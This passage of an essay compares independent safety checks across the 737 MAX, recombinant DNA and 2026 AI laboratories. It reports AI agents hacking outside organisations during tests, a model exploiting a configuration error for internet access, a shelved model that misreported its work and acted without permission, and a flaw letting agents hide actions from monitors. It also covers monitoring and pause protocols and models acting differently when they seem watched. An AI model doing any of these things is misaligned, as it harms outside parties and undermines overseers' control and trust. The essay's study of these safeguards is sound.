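The approval rules also shaped the design. Boeing could have developed a new aircraft, but a modified 737 was cheaper and quicker to certify, and it spared airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. Approval was easiest for the least novel option, and engineers then had to use new software to correct the handling of an old airframe.

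Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training for pilots. The FAA also took back the final inspection of each new MAX, which it had delegated to Boeing. In December 2020, Congress tightened supervision of company employees who do certification work for the FAA.

Flights of the existing MAX resumed, but later designs were delayed. Boeing had planned to deliver the smaller MAX 7 in 2019, and the larger MAX 10 and the long-range 777X in 2020. None of the three had FAA approval at the start of 2025. In May 2021 the FAA told Boeing that the 777X was not ready for an important stage of flight testing. Stricter review is only one possible reason for these delays. The pandemic reduced airlines' orders, the 777X had engine trouble, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, which renewed suspicion of Boeing.

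After the check was repaired, fewer new aircraft designs reached trials, and they did so later. The argument for the claim rests instead on whether people would use the aircraft. Airlines and passengers might have refused to return to the MAX without a review they could trust, much as doctors hesitated to use untested stents. Nobody has measured how large this effect was.

### AI laboratories in 2026

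In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own test until five days later, according to Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had also found that its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

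OpenAI stopped work several times that summer and autumn. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pauses up to 18 August. In a second incident, on 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic delayed its next model in November, although no incident had occurred. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

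| What stopped | Condition for going ahead | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet (July) | Stronger isolation, which staff checked one workload at a time | Some resumed soon, many were still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release (summer) | Attacks on its own defences to find gaps, and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
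| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run (summer) | Evidence of good behaviour from smaller runs | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models (September) | No internet access, and repair of flaws that its own agents found | 11 days |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model (November) | Better security for the model and better alignment, meaning that it behaves as intended | At least six weeks, to January |

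Much of what the companies built was containment, and only part of it was checking. If OpenAI now runs experiments it would otherwise have refused, that may be due more to the containment than to the tests.

The monitoring comes closest to what the report calls a check. Detectors scan a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The default is to stop, whereas the *Challenger* engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. By November OpenAI could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it may take up to an hour for anyone to give that order.

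The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model being monitored, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of computers could do only about five sixths as much of the monitored work. The pauses also changed the order of experiments, because OpenAI moved safety research to the new secure systems before other projects.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that its new requirements slow releases but give the company "greater confidence to safely move forward". OpenAI can observe the slowdown, but the benefit is a prediction. It has published no count of training runs before and after the requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether the confidence has led to more of them. The remaining experiments are narrower in one respect, because OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

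### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. In internal tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

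OpenAI hopes to train more models from the same base. A check that blocks one release can therefore lead to several more training runs, so a laboratory may run more experiments while fewer reach the public.

The decision may have had an ordinary commercial explanation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model. A firm would shelve such a product even if it posed no danger. GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old, so OpenAI lost little by skipping a version.

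The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general requirement that developers produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

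According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines tell developers to:

- clean the training tasks so that models are not rewarded for cheating
- track whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which this blocks the run
- keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter
- attack their own containment with partly trained models, to find the gaps
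- install monitors that can pause a run automatically.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's November document requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI's own advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Barkett and colleagues object to this kind of arrangement in general, likening AI companies that define, run and enforce their own safety rules to Boeing's self-certification.

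### Why the companies paused

The companies paused partly because they feared a catastrophe, but they also had other reasons. OpenAI had to find out what its agents had done and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Any company whose software broke into so many organisations would stop to repair it. The companies also had lawsuits, politicians and customers to consider.

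Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to damage control, since Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after dozens of technical staff had already moved, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. Still, only Anthropic knows whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November, and by the end of that month nobody could observe the delay's effects.

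OpenAI has complained about acting alone, saying that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Amodei would go further and let regulators block training as well as release. Either plan would replace voluntary pauses with a check that every developer must pass, a remedy also supported by the payoffs in the AI race experiment.

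The US government took a milder first step in October, when three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies recommend confirming that containment works before AI agents resume.

### When the test is the dangerous experiment

The Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation, and Taylor notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had hacked outsiders during testing. Checking for a dangerous ability may require letting the model use it, so the check can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

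The earlier model left this out, but it takes one more quantity. Let $t$ be the chance that testing a project causes the catastrophe. Without the test, the chance is $q$. With it, the chance is roughly $t + (1-s)q$, where $s$ is the catch rate. For small risks, testing makes people safer only if

$$t < sq.$$

With the earlier figures of a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 95% catch rate, the highest acceptable risk from the test itself is 0.95%. If a laboratory tests 20 versions of a model for every one it releases, the limit for each test falls to about 0.05%. Frequent testing catches problems earlier, but it also needs much better containment.

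OpenAI's latest method of testing its defences is to have teams of its strongest models try to escape from a system that has no internet connection. Before training resumed on 1 October, the models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. They also found one that attackers could have exploited in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so even a contained test can produce dangerous knowledge. OpenAI disclosed the flaw, and corrected versions of Brotli were released.

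Biologists faced the same problem when they tested whether bacteria carrying spliced DNA could infect mice. They used their strictest containment, and the test turned out to be harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI ran its test in containment that its agents could break.

### Outsiders inside the laboratory

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw an AI model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many dangers depend on the procedures around a model, for example on whether the company monitors every use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the dates support the conclusion.

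Taylor uses computer chips to make the same argument. A manufacturer that measures a silicon wafer after each step learns which step to fix, whereas a test at the end of the line shows only that the wafer failed. Taylor, who helped establish the US government's AI safety effort in 2023, thinks its main mistake was to leave the evaluators outside the laboratories, without the money or access to work inside them.

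Anthropic has begun to try the alternative. On 15 October 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says there that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and need to understand how evaluations can go wrong. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, except that Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of a model's design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. Other evaluators work under tighter terms. SecureBio, which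 studies biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

Evaluators with good access do find weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs, which leaves the check incomplete.

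It is doubtful that evaluators can keep pace with model releases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment ended on 16 March, and METR published the report nine weeks later, on 19 May. OpenAI had planned to replace GPT-6 Astra less than nine weeks after its release.

Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit includes. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, which six people can't do. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors that regulators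 station in large banks, but Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that those inspectors come in whole teams, with decades of established procedure behind them.

Close access can also weaken independence. Chiodo expects that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticize. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The FAA's relationship with Boeing gives their concern some support, although METR's staff, unlike Boeing's delegated engineers, don't work for the company they assess.

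The models may adapt too. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks and varied who the user appeared to be. The models answered somewhat more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to employees of AI companies. The differences were small on average, but they suggest that an evaluator with an employee's account might see slightly better behaviour than the public will.

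### Protection first, then trial and error

Of the three cases, recombinant DNA best fits the advice in Morone and Woodhouse's *Averting Catastrophe*. The NIH began with strict rules and relaxed them only when evidence supported doing so, so an early mistake would probably have stayed in the laboratory.

With the 737 MAX, by contrast, Boeing and the FAA relaxed the independent part of the check while the design was changing, because the record was good. Aviation recovered because it met Morone and Woodhouse's two conditions for learning from error: the industry survived the crashes, and investigators soon understood what had caused them. But the crashes killed all 346 people on board, and learning this way isn't possible with a technology whose first error could kill millions.

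The AI companies took precautions from the start, but these were too weak for the models they held, and the strict rules came after the incidents. In this respect AI looks more like nuclear power, where regulators kept tightening their rules, than like recombinant DNA. Nobody has yet found the equivalent of the feeble bacteria, a model that can do useful research but could not cause serious harm if it escaped. So far the errors have been bearable and people have learned of them quickly, though Hugging Face learned of July's break-in before OpenAI did.

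Containment also limits what developers can learn from a trial. A model trained without live internet access may first get it when OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work. Part of the uncertainty then remains until that later stage, where protection depends more on alignment and monitoring.

### What the selection leaves out

All three cases qualified because work stopped and then, at least in part, resumed or had a date for resuming. Suppose work stops in ten fields for lack of a check, and resumes in three after somebody builds one. A study of only those three would find that a check led to renewed work every time, although the other seven fields never recovered. The selection also leaves out teams that knew they had no check and carried on anyway. They would be evidence against the first step of the claim, since fear did not stop them.

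The cases also do not show what the same people would have done if they had not expected a check. Berg's colleagues might have lost patience by 1977, and OpenAI might have restarted its training within a month because its rivals had not stopped.

Even the counts of experiments before and after each stoppage are poor. There is a rough total for recombinant DNA and a handful of delayed designs for aircraft. For AI, the evidence is mostly the companies' own descriptions of what they paused. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress in perplexity over time, but a monthly count of the training runs it starts, pauses, resumes and abandons would be much better evidence of whether its new checks lead to more experiments or fewer.
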